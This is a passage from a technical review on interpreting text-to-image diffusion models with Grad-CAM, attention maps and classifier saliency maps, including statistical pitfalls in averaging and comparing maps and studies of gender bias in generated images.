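| A number computed from the denoiser's predicted noise | The denoiser | The generator, for that number at that step |

A separate network that scores the picture receives only the pixels, or the pixels and the prompt, so its Grad-CAM map would be identical if the same picture had come from a camera. Suppose an image generator generates a knife from a prompt that doesn't include one, and a safety classifier's map covers the knife. The map is good evidence that the classifier responds to the knife, but it doesn't show which word, attention head or denoising step put the knife there.

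Judge maps are therefore unsuitable for explaining the generator's inner workings, but they can be used even on pictures from closed services. They can also mark a part of the picture that no word in the prompt describes, such as a malformed hand, if the judge can detect the problem.

### Using classifier maps to repair pictures

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Visual Artifacts in Diffusion Models via Explainable AI-based Flaw Activation Maps*, used maps from a classifier to improve the generator's training. They trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network, to tell real pictures from generated ones, then applied Grad-CAM and similar methods to its score for "fake". They call the result a flaw activation map, reasoning that the regions that most influence this score are the ones that look wrong. Single maps were unstable, so they averaged them over each batch of pictures.

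The diffusion model's training uses the average map M in two ways. Instead of adding noise ε to a picture, the training procedure adds ε + λM, where λ is a small constant. The researchers describe this as stronger noise in the flawed regions, though the formula adds a fixed offset there, not more randomness. Inside the denoiser, the procedure also multiplies the attention keys and values by 1 + λM, with M resized to fit. It computes new maps at regular intervals as the generator improves. After training, the model generates pictures without any maps.

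Lee and colleagues measured the effect with Fréchet inception distance (FID; lower is better), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures in the feature space of a pretrained classifier.

| Model and training pictures | FID, standard training | FID, with flaw maps | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, celebrity faces | 8.985 | 8.369 | 6.9% |
| Latent diffusion, celebrity faces | 9.269 | 8.116 | 12.4% |
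| DDPM, flowers | 27.045 | 19.669 | 27.3% |
| DDPM, churches | 9.416 | 9.093 | 3.4% |
| Stable Diffusion, COCO scenes | 25.571 | 24.633 | 3.7% |

DDPM is an early diffusion model that works directly on pixels. Only the last row concerns text-to-image generation, and its gain is among the smallest. For both latent models, the researchers used the maps only in the attention layers because they considered the noise change unsuitable for the latent space. The Stable Diffusion result is also a single number for each version, reported without the spread across repeated runs.

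A lower FID is only indirect evidence that the maps mark flaws. Faces and flowers usually sit in the middle of the frame, so giving the middle extra weight in training might lower FID even if the maps don't mark flaws. Averaging over a batch makes this explanation more likely, since it keeps what the pictures have in common and blurs the flaws of any single one. The explanation also fits the smaller gains for churches and COCO's everyday scenes, where the layout varies more, although five comparisons with different models and data can't establish it.

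Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, kept a separate map for each picture and tested the result on people. They wanted to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 less prone to sexualised images without disturbing the rest of what it draws. An existing method called DRaFT adjusts a generator's weights to raise a reward, here a safety classifier's score. It often does so by producing an entirely different picture. Focus-N-Fix adds a penalty for changes outside the problem region, so training maximises

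r(Î) − β · ‖(1 − M) ⊙ (Î₀ − Î)‖

where r is the reward, Î₀ is the original model's picture, Î is the new model's picture from the same prompt and starting noise, M is a mask that equals 1 in the problem region, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

For sexualised and violent content, Xing and colleagues derived the mask from a convolutional classifier using gradient saliency, a relative of Grad-CAM that traces the score's gradient back to regions of the picture. They smoothed the resulting map, kept its main connected regions and widened them slightly. For distorted objects, they used a different model, trained on human feedback to predict a heat map directly.

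To evaluate the safety version, they chose 100 prompts for which the original model produced sexualised pictures. Eleven people compared each new picture with the original, and the researchers counted a change as clear when the votes differed by a margin of three:

| Method | Safety improved | Safety worsened | Prompt match or visual quality worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | 59% | 11% | 52% |
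| DRaFT with the region penalty (Focus-N-Fix) | 69% | 1% | 26% |
| Reward guidance | 48% | 3% | 42% |
| Reward guidance with a region mask | 51% | 6% | 27% |

Reward guidance steers each generation towards a higher reward without changing the model's weights. For both methods, the mask mainly reduced damage to the rest of the picture. It also improved safety by ten percentage points with DRaFT, but made little difference to safety with guidance.

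These are better tests of a classifier map than an FID score, because they compare each method with and without the mask and use human judgments of the outcome. They show that the masks were accurate enough to be useful, but not that the edges were right, since a looser mask around a person's body would probably have much the same effect.

### Do the maps mark what people notice?

A classifier that separates real pictures from generated ones may rely on traces that no person would see. Ristori, Bindini and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026). They trained a separate classifier for each of 40 combinations of generator and picture collection, using 45,000 real and 45,000 generated pictures for each. The generators included diffusion models and several older designs. Each generator was trained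 on a single collection, such as the FFHQ face photographs, so the study doesn't cover pictures made from free-form prompts.

On FFHQ, the classifiers recognised 99.5 per cent of the fakes from the generator they were trained on, but only 0.03 per cent of the fakes from other generators. Ristori and colleagues conclude that the classifiers learn the particular traces of one generator, not general features of fake images. A flaw map from such a classifier may therefore mark those traces, which may not coincide with visible defects.

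The researchers then used the maps to grade the generators. Their main method was not Grad-CAM but integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline image, moves in small steps to the actual picture, adds up the gradient at each pixel along the way and multiplies the total by the pixel's overall change. They took the median strength of each map, averaged it over many pictures to get s, and combined it with the classifier's accuracy a:

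score = a + a^100 · (1 − s)

The large exponent means that the map counts only when the classifier is almost always right. With an accuracy of 0.99, a^100 is about 0.37, and with 0.95 it is only 0.006. The researchers compared this score with how often people mistook real pictures for generated ones or the reverse. A good measure should give a correlation near −1, since people make more errors when the generator is better:

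| Measure | CIFAR10 | ImageNet | FFHQ | LSUN Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | −0.96 | 0.37 | −0.59 | −0.11 |
| Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features | −0.98 | −0.76 | −0.50 | −0.94 |
| Accuracy combined with integrated gradients | −0.77 | −0.69 | −0.90 | −0.96 |

The combined score was the most consistent of the three and reached statistical significance on all four collections. However, the Fréchet distance with DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, agreed better with people on CIFAR10 and ImageNet. Each collection had only 7 to 13 generators, so small differences between the correlations mean little.

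With the specialised classifiers, images from generators that fooled people more often tended to produce larger saliency values. A strong map therefore doesn't mean that an image has many visible flaws, although a reader would naturally interpret it that way.

When Ristori and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with Grad-CAM or two of its variants, the maps agreed only weakly with human judgement on the larger pictures. The maps had a resolution of about 7 × 7 cells and tended to highlight similar central areas whichever generator the classifier was trained on. They seemed to work quite well on CIFAR10, whose pictures are only 32 × 32 pixels. The weak agreement on larger pictures is a serious problem for flaw activation maps, which also apply Grad-CAM to a real-or-fake classifier, although Lee and colleagues used a different network and their purpose may tolerate coarser maps. Grad-CAM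 is better suited to scoring models that detect something large and recognisable, such as a weapon, than to those that detect fine irregularities of texture.

### Matching scores and the problem of transformers

Image-text matching scores let the analyst link a map to the prompt. Many models that compute these scores are transformers, which have no convolutional channels, so it isn't obvious what step 3 of Grad-CAM should average over. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited how researchers deal with this in 175 classification, segmentation and vision-language papers that apply Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a transformer.

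A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each patch by a vector. A common way to apply Grad-CAM to it is to treat each entry of the vector as a channel and each patch as a location. The four steps then work as before.

Other papers use the attention weights in place of channels. Here Wall and colleagues distinguish two calculations that often go by the same name. Let A_hi be the weight that head h gives to patch i, and g_hi the gradient of the target score with respect to that weight. The channel-weighted version treats each head as a channel and averages its gradients over the N patches:

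α_h = (1/N) Σ_i g_hi

L_i = ReLU(Σ_h α_h A_hi)

The alternative multiplies each weight by its own gradient and keeps the positive products:

R_hi = ReLU(g_hi · A_hi)

The second calculation is based on *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which multiplied gradients by relevance values traced back through the network. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a method for vision-language models, multiplies the gradients directly by the attention weights before combining the heads. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) explains that the product is large only where the model used a connection and the connection helped the current prediction.

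Channel weighting and entry-by-entry multiplication can produce very different maps. Suppose one head has attention (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and gradients (−1, 2, 1, 0). The gradients average 0.5, so the channel-weighted map is (0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05) and is brightest at the first patch. Multiplying entry by entry gives (−0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0), which becomes (0, 0.4, 0.1, 0) after negative values are set to zero. The first patch is now dark and the second is brightest. With one head, channel weighting can only brighten, dim or erase the whole attention map, while entry-by-entry multiplication can change the relative brightness of its patches. With several heads, channel weighting in effect selects among them, much as Park and colleagues did for word maps, but the selection depends on the target score.

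Wall and colleagues consider the entry-by-entry product related to Grad-CAM but different from both the classical method and plain attention maps. They don't rank the two, but they complain that readers often can't tell which one a paper used. Of the 175 papers, 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods for convolutional networks. Just 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that had done so, and these 26 used 13 distinct methods.

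The choice of layer adds to the ambiguity. For a single standard vision transformer, Wall and colleagues counted well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps of the same picture and class. Some covered the dog in the picture, some covered its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Maps from the last layer could be nearly blank, because the classifier computes the score from a summary token and the patches in that layer no longer affect it. An author who tries several settings and publishes the most convincing map can easily mistake an effect of the setting for a finding about the model.

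Grad-CAM can produce a separate map for each word of a prompt when applied to a matching model with cross-attention, such as BLIP. The target is the model's score for how well the text matches the image, and the features are the attention weights between the word and the image patches. In Wall and colleagues' example, the map changed substantially with both the word and the layer. The gradients for ordinary words can vanish in late layers because the model computes the score from the summary token. One remedy is to apply the summary token's gradient-based head weights to every word's attention map. The maps for "apple" and "table" then use the same head weights and differ only in their attention.

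CLIP, by contrast, encodes the picture and the text separately and then compares the results, so it has no attention weights between words and patches. An analyst can still use the similarity between picture and text as the target and take features from the image encoder, but Eshghi and colleagues note that such maps depend on how the prompt is worded. For example, "apple" and "a photo of an apple" are different targets and can produce different maps.

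The matching score is most useful for checking whether a generated picture contains what the prompt describes. It can't show whether the generator drew an apple because of the word "apple" or would have drawn one on any wooden table.

### Gradients inside the denoiser

Grad-CAM can describe the generator only if the score it explains depends on the generator's own features. Tang and colleagues considered using gradients when they designed DAAM but rejected them as intractable, because they would need a backward pass for every pixel at every time step. A 512 × 512 pixel image generated in 30 steps would need nearly 7.9 million passes.

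The objection holds for Tang and colleagues' question, how a word affects each pixel separately. Backpropagation computes the gradient of one number with respect to everything that fed into it, so each pixel needs its own pass. A single target score needs only one pass per step, so mapping every step of a 30-step run takes 30 passes.

DRaFT sends the gradient of a reward back through the denoising process, although Xing and colleagues limited it to the last two steps to save computation. An analyst could backpropagate a safety classifier's score to the denoiser's channels in the same way. The map would then use the denoiser's features, but the classifier would still define what counts as important. If the gradient covered only the last two steps, it would leave out anything that earlier steps contributed.

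A score built from the denoiser's output avoids the judge. For example, the analyst could run the denoiser twice on the same latent, once with the full prompt and once without the word "apple", and add up the squared difference between the two noise predictions over a region R:

D = Σ_{i in R} (ε_i(with "apple") − ε_i(without "apple"))²

Applying Grad-CAM to the gradient of D with respect to the channels in the first run would locate the features that support the word's effect on that region. The result is much narrower than a DAAM map because it covers one region at one step, and a different region or step would need a new calculation. The Grad-CAM map might also highlight places outside R, since the denoiser uses distant parts of the picture to predict the noise in any one part.

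Removing a word from the prompt can change the whole picture, but gradients predict only the effect of very small changes. A gradient map at one step may therefore be correct and still be little help in predicting the picture that would result if the word were left out from the start.

There is very little evidence on how well any of this works. We know of no published study that applies Grad-CAM to the internal channels of a text-to-image denoiser, although one may exist in so large a literature. The closest is *ASCG* (2026), which suppresses unwanted concepts while a diffusion model generates an image. *ASCG* runs Grad-CAM at intermediate denoising steps on a classifier that takes the noisy latent and the step number as input. The channels and the score both belong to this classifier, which is easy to confuse with the generator because it is itself a U-Net. The maps therefore show where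 the classifier detects the concept in a partly denoised image, not how the generator produces it. They help in deciding where to intervene, and they are available earlier than maps from a classifier that needs finished images.

*Diffusion-CAM* (2026) applies a Grad-CAM-style calculation inside a diffusion model, but its models give text answers to questions about pictures, and the maps show which parts of the input picture supported the answer. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for studying text-to-image models, describes interpretability methods for diffusion systems as fragmented and specific to particular architectures, which may partly explain the gap.

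Older models would be easier to start with. The U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has convolutional channels on a grid, so the original Grad-CAM formula applies unchanged once the analyst has chosen a score, a layer and a step. The outputs of its cross-attention layers also keep the image's layout, whereas those in the vision-language models that Wall and colleagues discuss correspond to words. A diffusion transformer such as FLUX has image tokens in place of channels, and an analyst would have to make and report all the choices that most of the 175 papers left out.

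## Averaging and comparing maps across sets of images

A word map or a Grad-CAM map describes one picture. A researcher has to combine the maps of many pictures to find out whether a generator tends to fail in the same place, or whether two words usually share a region. Averaging the maps pixel by pixel is the obvious method, but it works only if the things of interest stay in the same place, which they rarely do in generated pictures.

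### What a pixel-by-pixel average loses

Suppose each picture in a set is divided into four patches, and the map for "apple" sums to one. In half of the pictures, the apple is in the first patch and the map is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). In the other half, it is in the third patch and the map is (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1). The average is (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1), which has two moderately bright patches, unlike the map of any single picture. With more pictures and more apple positions, the average becomes a faint, diffuse area, usually around the middle of the frame, where generators tend to put the main subject.

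The average also misrepresents how concentrated the attention is. Xiao and Legrady measured concentration by entropy,

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of the map's total at location i. Entropy is 0 when all the attention is in one place and ln N when it is spread evenly over N places. Each of the two apple maps has an entropy of 0.94, but their average has 1.19, and the maximum for four patches is 1.39. Someone who measured only the average map would conclude that the model spreads its attention more widely than it does in any single picture. Xiao and Legrady avoided this by computing the entropy for each seed first and averaging afterwards.

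The order of averaging and comparing also matters for overlap. Suppose the apple is on the left and the table on the right in one picture, and the other way round in the next. The two words' maps don't overlap in either picture. But if we average each word's maps first, both words end up with (0.5, 0.5) for the left and right halves, and they seem to overlap completely. The order doesn't matter for subtraction, because the average of the differences always equals the difference of the averages.

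Pixel-by-pixel averages are useful for studying position itself. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small models from scratch to draw two coloured shapes from prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". In one of these models, an attention head responded to "above" with a smooth gradient that was strongest at the top of the picture. The gradient was present at the first denoising step, when the latent was still pure noise, so it did not depend on where the shapes would end up. Averaging over seeds would preserve this kind of pattern but blur the map of a head that attends to the square wherever it appears.

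### Aligning maps and pooling within parts

One remedy is to align the maps before averaging them. For portraits, a landmark detector can find the eyes and mouth in each picture, and software can then warp the picture and its map to match these points to a template. If the faces look in roughly the same direction, the average can then separate the mouth from the left eye. Hands are much harder to align because fingers bend and hide one another, and a hand with six fingers does not match a template with five. Alignment is therefore likely to fail on the pictures that matter most to someone studying malformed hands. Warping also changes areas, so if it doubles the area of a patch, the analyst has to halve the values there to keep the patch's total the same.

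Another remedy is to pool the map's values by named part instead of by exact position. A segmentation model outlines the hands, face and background in each picture, and the analyst sums or averages the map inside each outline. The values for hands can then be compared across pictures even when the hands are in different places.

Wang and colleagues did this on a large scale because they thought that plain averages over pictures and prompts could hide specific interactions. For each of 96 prompts, they generated 49 pictures in 14 denoising steps and recorded all the attention maps. Simple image-processing code found the square, triangle, circle and background in each picture. The researchers also sorted the prompt's tokens into categories such as shapes, colours and spatial relations. For each layer, step and head, they then computed

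S = Σ_ij A_ij · M_i · W_j

where A_ij is the attention that location i gives to token j, M_i is the degree to which location i belongs to the chosen shape, and W_j is 1 for tokens in the chosen category and 0 for the rest. Averaging S over the steps leaves one number per head, which shows how strongly that head connects, say, relation words with the first-named object. The researchers used this procedure, which they call attention synopsis, to search more than 10 million maps.

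It worked well on a model whose text encoder gave each word a fixed random vector plus a marker of its position in the prompt. One of the model's 144 heads dominated the connection between relation words and the first-named object, and another linked each shape with its own shape word. When Wang and colleagues removed the first head's contribution from relation words, the share of pictures with the correct spatial relation fell from 67 to 33 per cent. Removing the second head's contribution from object words lowered shape accuracy from 90 to 76 per cent. Other heads had little effect in either test. The pooled maps alone could not have shown these effects, but the researchers used them to choose which heads to test.

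The same search found no clear relation head in a model that used the text encoder T5, although this model learned to place the shapes about equally well. Masking the relation words hardly affected its pictures, but masking the second shape word lowered the accuracy of shapes, colour binding and relations by 50 per cent. T5 had mixed the information about the relation into the vector for the shape, so the category "relation words" no longer contained most of what the researchers were looking for. They found one or two relation heads in this model by comparing the heads' learned weights with ideal gradients, without using any pictures.

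Most practical generators use text encoders that mix information between words in this way, so the failure with T5 is probably more relevant to them than the success with random vectors. Wang and colleagues also tried their tools on the ready-made text-to-image model PixArt-Sigma. It reached more than trivial accuracy on only 8 of 30 object pairs, which left few correct pictures to explain. Head screening still picked out a few candidate heads, and masking tokens suggested that both relation words and object words carried spatial information.

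Averaging over denoising steps can also hide brief activity. The head that linked shapes with their words was active mainly in steps 4 to 8 of 14, so a mean over all steps understates its activity. The researchers' procedure also allows taking the maximum over steps, which keeps brief activity visible but is more sensitive to noise.

### Reducing each map to a number

The most flexible approach is to reduce each map to a number and compare the numbers like any other measurements. The common choices answer different questions:

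| Number | How to compute it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mass in a region | Add up the map inside the region and divide by the map's total | Where in the region the attention falls |
| Entropy | −Σ p ln p over the rescaled map | Where in the picture the attention is |
| Overlap of two words | Intersection over union of their two regions | How strong either map is |
| Change between steps | Add up the absolute differences between successive maps | Whether the map moved, spread or shrank |

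Xiao and Legrady combined several of these numbers with averaged maps. Their 60 prompts fall into families that add one element at a time, such as an object alone, an object with an attribute, or an object with a background. Because they ran every prompt with the same 16 seeds, they could compare two words within each picture. For words A and B, they calculated the entropy difference H_A − H_B for each seed and then averaged the differences, so that any effect a seed has on both words cancels out.

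To keep the spatial information, Xiao and Legrady placed four panels next to the curves: the map of A, the map of B, the smaller of the two values at each location, and the signed difference A − B. For "a red apple on a wooden table", averaged over the 16 seeds, the late map of "apple" was compact and that of "table" spread over the surface around it. Attribute words such as "red" often overlapped with their object, while background words were more clearly separate from it. Xiao and Legrady note that these patterns match prior expectations and consider them useful partly as a baseline for spotting odd cases. They tested only Stable Diffusion 1.5, and they describe their user study, which had eight participants, as formative evidence. The apple average is probably tidy because the prompt largely determines the layout. The panel would be much less readable for a prompt that lets the apple appear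 anywhere.

The measured overlap between two words' maps depends on whether researchers combine the layers before measuring it or average separate measurements afterwards. Chakraborty and colleagues' *BIASMAP* study compared both methods for gender words and occupation words, using the same pictures and words. The overlap averaged 0.363 when they added up the maps from all layers first, and 0.461 when they measured it in each block of the U-Net and then averaged the results. In five occupations that they examined more closely, the overlap was as low as 0.15 to 0.19 in a coarse 16 × 16 block and reached 0.48 in a fine 64 × 64 block. A published overlap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when the researchers combined the layers.

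### How scaling can hide or create differences

Before comparing maps, many researchers rescale each one so that its highest value is 1. This makes single maps easier to read, but it can hide differences in the amount of attention. Suppose the raw values for "hands" are (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) in the normal version of a picture and (0.08, 0.04, 0.02, 0.02) in the version that goes wrong, so the word received a tenth of the attention in the second picture. After rescaling, both maps are (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and subtracting one from the other gives zero everywhere.

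Rescaling can also create false differences. Suppose the raw values are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) in the normal picture and (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) in the other, so only the first patch has changed. The rescaled maps are (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and the difference map is (0, −0.5, −0.25, −0.25). It shows no change in the first patch and a drop in the other three, even though their raw values stayed the same. A single extreme value is enough to cause this, and such values are common in attention maps.

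| Scaling | What it preserves | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Strength and shape | Nothing, but prompts of different lengths are hard to compare because their tokens compete for the same attention |
| Division by each map's own maximum | Shape | Strength |
| Division by each map's own total | The share of attention at each location | Strength |
| A mask of the brightest 30 per cent, say | The location of the brightest part | Strength and the size of the bright area |
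| Division of all maps by one common number | Shape and relative strength | Only the original units |

For a comparison between sets of images, it is usually best to divide all the maps in both sets by the same number. This number could come from the normal images, for instance the average of their maps' maximum values. Dividing each map by its own total is also reasonable if the question is where the attention goes and not how much there is, but readers then need the raw totals as well.

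### Probe and normal samples

Many questions about failures require comparing two sets of images. A probe sample is an image, with its prompt and seed, that the model generated under a condition suspected of causing failure, such as a rare word or an unusual pose. A normal sample is an image generated without this condition that otherwise matches the probe sample as closely as possible. These are working definitions, since papers use the words loosely and "probe" in machine learning more often means a small classifier trained on a network's internal features. Studies of memorised training images and of backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) make the same kind of comparison under other names.

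As an invented example, suppose a researcher suspects that guitars cause malformed hands. The probe prompt is "a man resting his hands on a guitar" and the normal prompt is "a man resting his hands on a table". A sound comparison would then go roughly as follows:

1. Match the prompts, so that they differ only in the suspected condition and preferably have the same number of tokens.
2. Generate both versions with the same seeds, guidance scale and number of steps.
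3. Decide on the measurement, the region and the scaling before looking at the results.
4. Subtract within each pair and report the average difference with an interval.
5. Repeat the test on prompts and seeds that played no part in choosing the region.

The researcher generates 100 images of each kind, outlines the hands and measures how much of the attention mass of "hands" falls inside them. The mean is 0.30 in the probe images and 0.42 in the normal ones, and the standard deviation is 0.12 in both sets. If we treat the two sets as independent, the standard error of the difference is

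√(0.12²/100 + 0.12²/100) ≈ 0.017

The difference of 0.12 is about seven times its standard error. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.15, so chance alone would very rarely produce a difference this large.

Even a clear difference between the two sets doesn't make the measurement a good detector for single images. The means are only one standard deviation apart, so if the values in both sets follow a bell curve, the probe image will have the higher attention mass in about a quarter of random pairs with one image from each set.

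Shared seeds can make the estimate more precise. If the correlation between the two images of a pair is r, the standard error becomes

0.12 · √(2(1 − r)/100)

which is 0.012 for r = 0.5 and still 0.017 for r = 0. How much pairing helps depends on how much of the scene survives the change of prompt. Hertz and colleagues found that changing one word often rearranges the whole picture even with the same seed, so researchers should measure the correlation and not assume it.

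A hundred images also provide less evidence about a concept if they come from only a few prompts. The example has one pair of prompts, so strictly speaking the interval applies to those two prompts and not to guitars in general. With ten pairs of prompts and ten seeds for each, the cautious approach is to average the differences within each pair and treat the results as ten measurements instead of a hundred.

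None of these calculations corrects for a poor choice of measurement. Suppose that, because a guitar hides parts of the fingers, the visible hands cover 5 per cent of the image area in the probe set and 7 per cent in the normal set. The attention mass per unit of area is then the same in both sets, at 0.30/0.05 = 6 and 0.42/0.07 = 6. The total mass is lower in the probe set only because less of the hands is visible. Reports of attention mass should therefore include the size of the region.

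### Testing a whole difference map

The researcher could subtract the average normal map from the average probe map and look for places that stand out, instead of measuring one region. This requires aligned pictures and creates a multiple-testing problem. A 16 × 16 map has 256 cells. If nothing differs between the two sets and the researcher tests each cell at the 5 per cent level, about 13 cells (256 × 0.05 = 12.8) will appear significant on average. These false positives tend to clump because neighbouring cells have similar values, and clumps look much more like a real region than scattered cells would.

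The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each cell needs a p-value of at most 0.05/256, or about 0.0002. This is safe but strict, because it ignores the similarity between neighbouring cells. A permutation test accounts for that similarity. The researcher randomly swaps the labels "probe" and "normal" within pairs, recomputes the difference map and records its largest value. After a thousand shuffles, a cell in the real map counts as different only if it exceeds 95 per cent of these largest values.

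Wang and colleagues shuffled labels in a similar way, though for text vectors and not for maps. They tested whether a word's vector contains information about the spatial relation in the prompt, with the formula

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real result) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The number of shuffles limits how small p can get. The reported value, 0.0099, is the lowest that 100 shuffles can give, so no shuffle matched the real result.

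A researcher who searches 256 cells for the largest difference and reports that difference from the same images will overestimate it on average, because the search favours cells where chance inflated the difference. Finding the region in one half of the data and measuring it in the held-out half avoids this bias. The halves should contain different prompts, since two images from the same prompt can be so similar that the second half is hardly a new test. Thresholds, layers and attention heads should also be chosen on one half and tested on the other. Park and colleagues, however, chose their 30 heads on the same images they used to report the improvement.

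### Overlap and grammar

Tang and colleagues used overlap to study how the grammar of a prompt relates to the layout of the picture. They took 1,000 COCO captions, generated one picture for each and let a parser identify pairs of words in which one, the dependent, attaches to another, the head. (This head is a grammatical term and has nothing to do with attention heads.) In "rusty shovel", the head is "shovel" and the dependent is "rusty". The ten most common relations gave 8,000 pairs. For each pair, the researchers turned the two word maps into regions and computed which share of each region lies inside the other, in per cent:

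| Relation | Example, dependent in italics | Share of dependent's region inside head's | Share of head's region inside dependent's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words | | 65.1 | 66.1 | 1.0 |
| Compound noun | *ice* cream | 71.3 | 71.5 | 0.2 |
| Punctuation | a comma | 68.2 | 70.0 | 1.8 |
| Joined by "and" | cat and *dog* | 58.0 | 56.1 | 1.9 |
| Article | *the* dog | 54.8 | 52.2 | 2.6 |
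| Preposition | *on* the table | 51.7 | 58.1 | 6.4 |
| Clause describing a noun | man *holding* a cup | 67.4 | 79.3 | 11.9 |
| Subject of a verb | *dog* runs | 76.4 | 63.9 | 12.5 |
| Adjective | *rusty* shovel | 62.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 |
| Phrase with "of" | pile of *oranges* | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| Object of a verb | throws a *ball* | 75.6 | 46.3 | 29.3 |
| Two words for the same thing | | 84.8 | 77.4 | 7.4 |

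Tang and colleagues count one word as dominating the other when the gap exceeds 10 points. Verbs tend to dominate their subjects and objects. The row for clauses fits this pattern because the verb is the dependent there. They suggest that a verb such as "throws" relates to the surroundings as well as to the people and things involved. They had expected nouns to dominate their adjectives but found the reverse. An adjective's region covers 77.6 per cent of the noun's region but also extends well beyond it. They attribute this to entanglement, in which the model doesn't separate an object's features from those of the scene.

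"Dominates" is a strong word for this measurement. Both shares have the same numerator, the area common to the two regions, so in any single pair the word with the larger region always dominates, whether it contains the other region or barely overlaps it. Because the threshold is relative to each map's own maximum, even a weak map gets a very large region if it is nearly flat. The results for adjectives are good evidence that their maps spread more widely than those of nouns, but much weaker evidence that adjectives control more of the picture.

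The row for unrelated words is perhaps the most useful for other researchers. Their regions had an average intersection over union of 47.5 per cent, compared with 43.4 per cent for all grammatically related pairs and roughly 38 per cent for nouns joined by "and". This is probably because many captions describe one main subject, and the maps of most words in the caption fall on it. An overlap of nearly half is therefore not evidence that two words are related. Only words for the same thing overlapped much more than unrelated words, at 66.6 per cent.

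### Gender and the rest of the picture

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, compared matched prompts on a much larger scale. They built about 73,000 triplets of prompts that differ only in a word for gender, such as "a person in a park", "a woman in a park" and "a man in a park", and used the same seed for all three prompts in a triplet. They took the prompts from four collections of captions and a set of sentences about professions, and generated the images with three versions of Stable Diffusion.

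The researchers used the maps to sort objects, and so avoided averaging positions. They turned the DAAM map of each noun in the prompt into a mask with a threshold of 0.35, while a separate system detected and outlined the objects in the picture. An object counted as "guided" if the mask of at least one noun covered more than 70 per cent of it. (For people the requirement was 25 per cent, because the attention often covers only the face.) For the prompt "young women having a picnic at the park during daytime", the groups look like this:

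- explicitly guided: the prompt names the object and a mask covers it
- implicitly guided: the prompt doesn't name it, but a mask covers it, like a basket under the mask of "picnic"
- explicitly independent: the prompt names it, but no mask covers it, like the park
- implicitly independent: neither applies, like the grass
- hidden: the prompt contains the noun, but the detector finds no such object, like "daytime"

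Wu and colleagues then used chi-square tests to check whether the object counts in each group differed between the genders. The counts differed in every collection of prompts for both implicit groups, but most collections showed no significant difference for the other three groups. The objects a user asks for therefore seem to appear at similar rates for men and women, while the objects the model adds on its own depend on gender. In Stable Diffusion 2.0 with one of the caption sets, 97 per cent of the implicitly guided ties came from the masculine prompts, compared with 27 per cent of the children and 9 per cent of the dresses.

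The evidence for added objects is strong. The researchers repeated the test with a single caption, "person looks at the falling balloons at the conclusion", its two gendered versions and 1,000 seeds. The added objects again differed, so a chance mix of prompts can't be the reason. The evidence that requested objects don't differ is weaker, because the tests that found no significant difference may have had too little data. Consistent with this, the explicit groups did differ in the largest collection, COCO, which had 51,219 triplets, while the smallest had only 418. Chi-square tests also treat every object as a separate observation, although a suit and a tie usually appear together, so the very small p-values for added objects overstate the evidence.

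The maps contribute less to these results than the five groups suggest, because the tests compare numbers of objects and the maps only determine which group each object belongs to. Since a mask has to cover the object but can be any size, a word with a broad, faint map could "guide" half of the picture. The detector also makes errors. In a check of 346 nouns from 100 prompts, people and the detector agreed that 227 were present. Of the other 119, the detector found 8 that people did not see and missed others that they did, including "woman" ten times and "street" seven times. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses more objects for one gender would bias the results.

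They also found that pictures from neutral prompts resemble those from masculine prompts more than those from feminine ones. The differences are small but consistent. For one caption set and Stable Diffusion 2.0, the similarity of the detected objects was 0.425 between neutral and masculine pictures and 0.382 between neutral and feminine ones. The neutral-masculine similarity was also higher in all five collections and all three models.

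### Gender and occupation

In *BIASMAP*, Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether the model places gender and occupation in the same part of the picture. They generated 100 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 for each of 20 occupations, from prompts such as "A photo of the face of a nurse". They mapped occupation and gender with OVAM, kept the brightest 30 per cent of each map and measured the overlap. They also used CLIP to label the gender in each picture, and measured imbalance as the difference between the shares of men and women. A difference of 0.59 means that about 80 of every 100 pictures show the same gender.

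| Method | Imbalance between men and women | Overlap of gender and occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.363 |
| FairDiffusion | 0.14 | 0.393 |
| H-Space | 0.09 | 0.312 |
| BiasMap guidance | 0.48 | 0.215 |

FairDiffusion, which varies the gender in the prompt, made the pictures far more balanced but did not reduce the overlap. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a model can produce balanced results while still associating occupations with gender internally. Their own method, which computes the overlap during generation and steers the latent towards lower values, reduced the overlap considerably but left most of the imbalance in place. Because the method minimises the overlap directly, the low overlap is not independent evidence of success. The study gives an overlap of 0.189 in its main results for the method combined with FairDiffusion, but its separate figures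 for the 20 occupations average about 0.30, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

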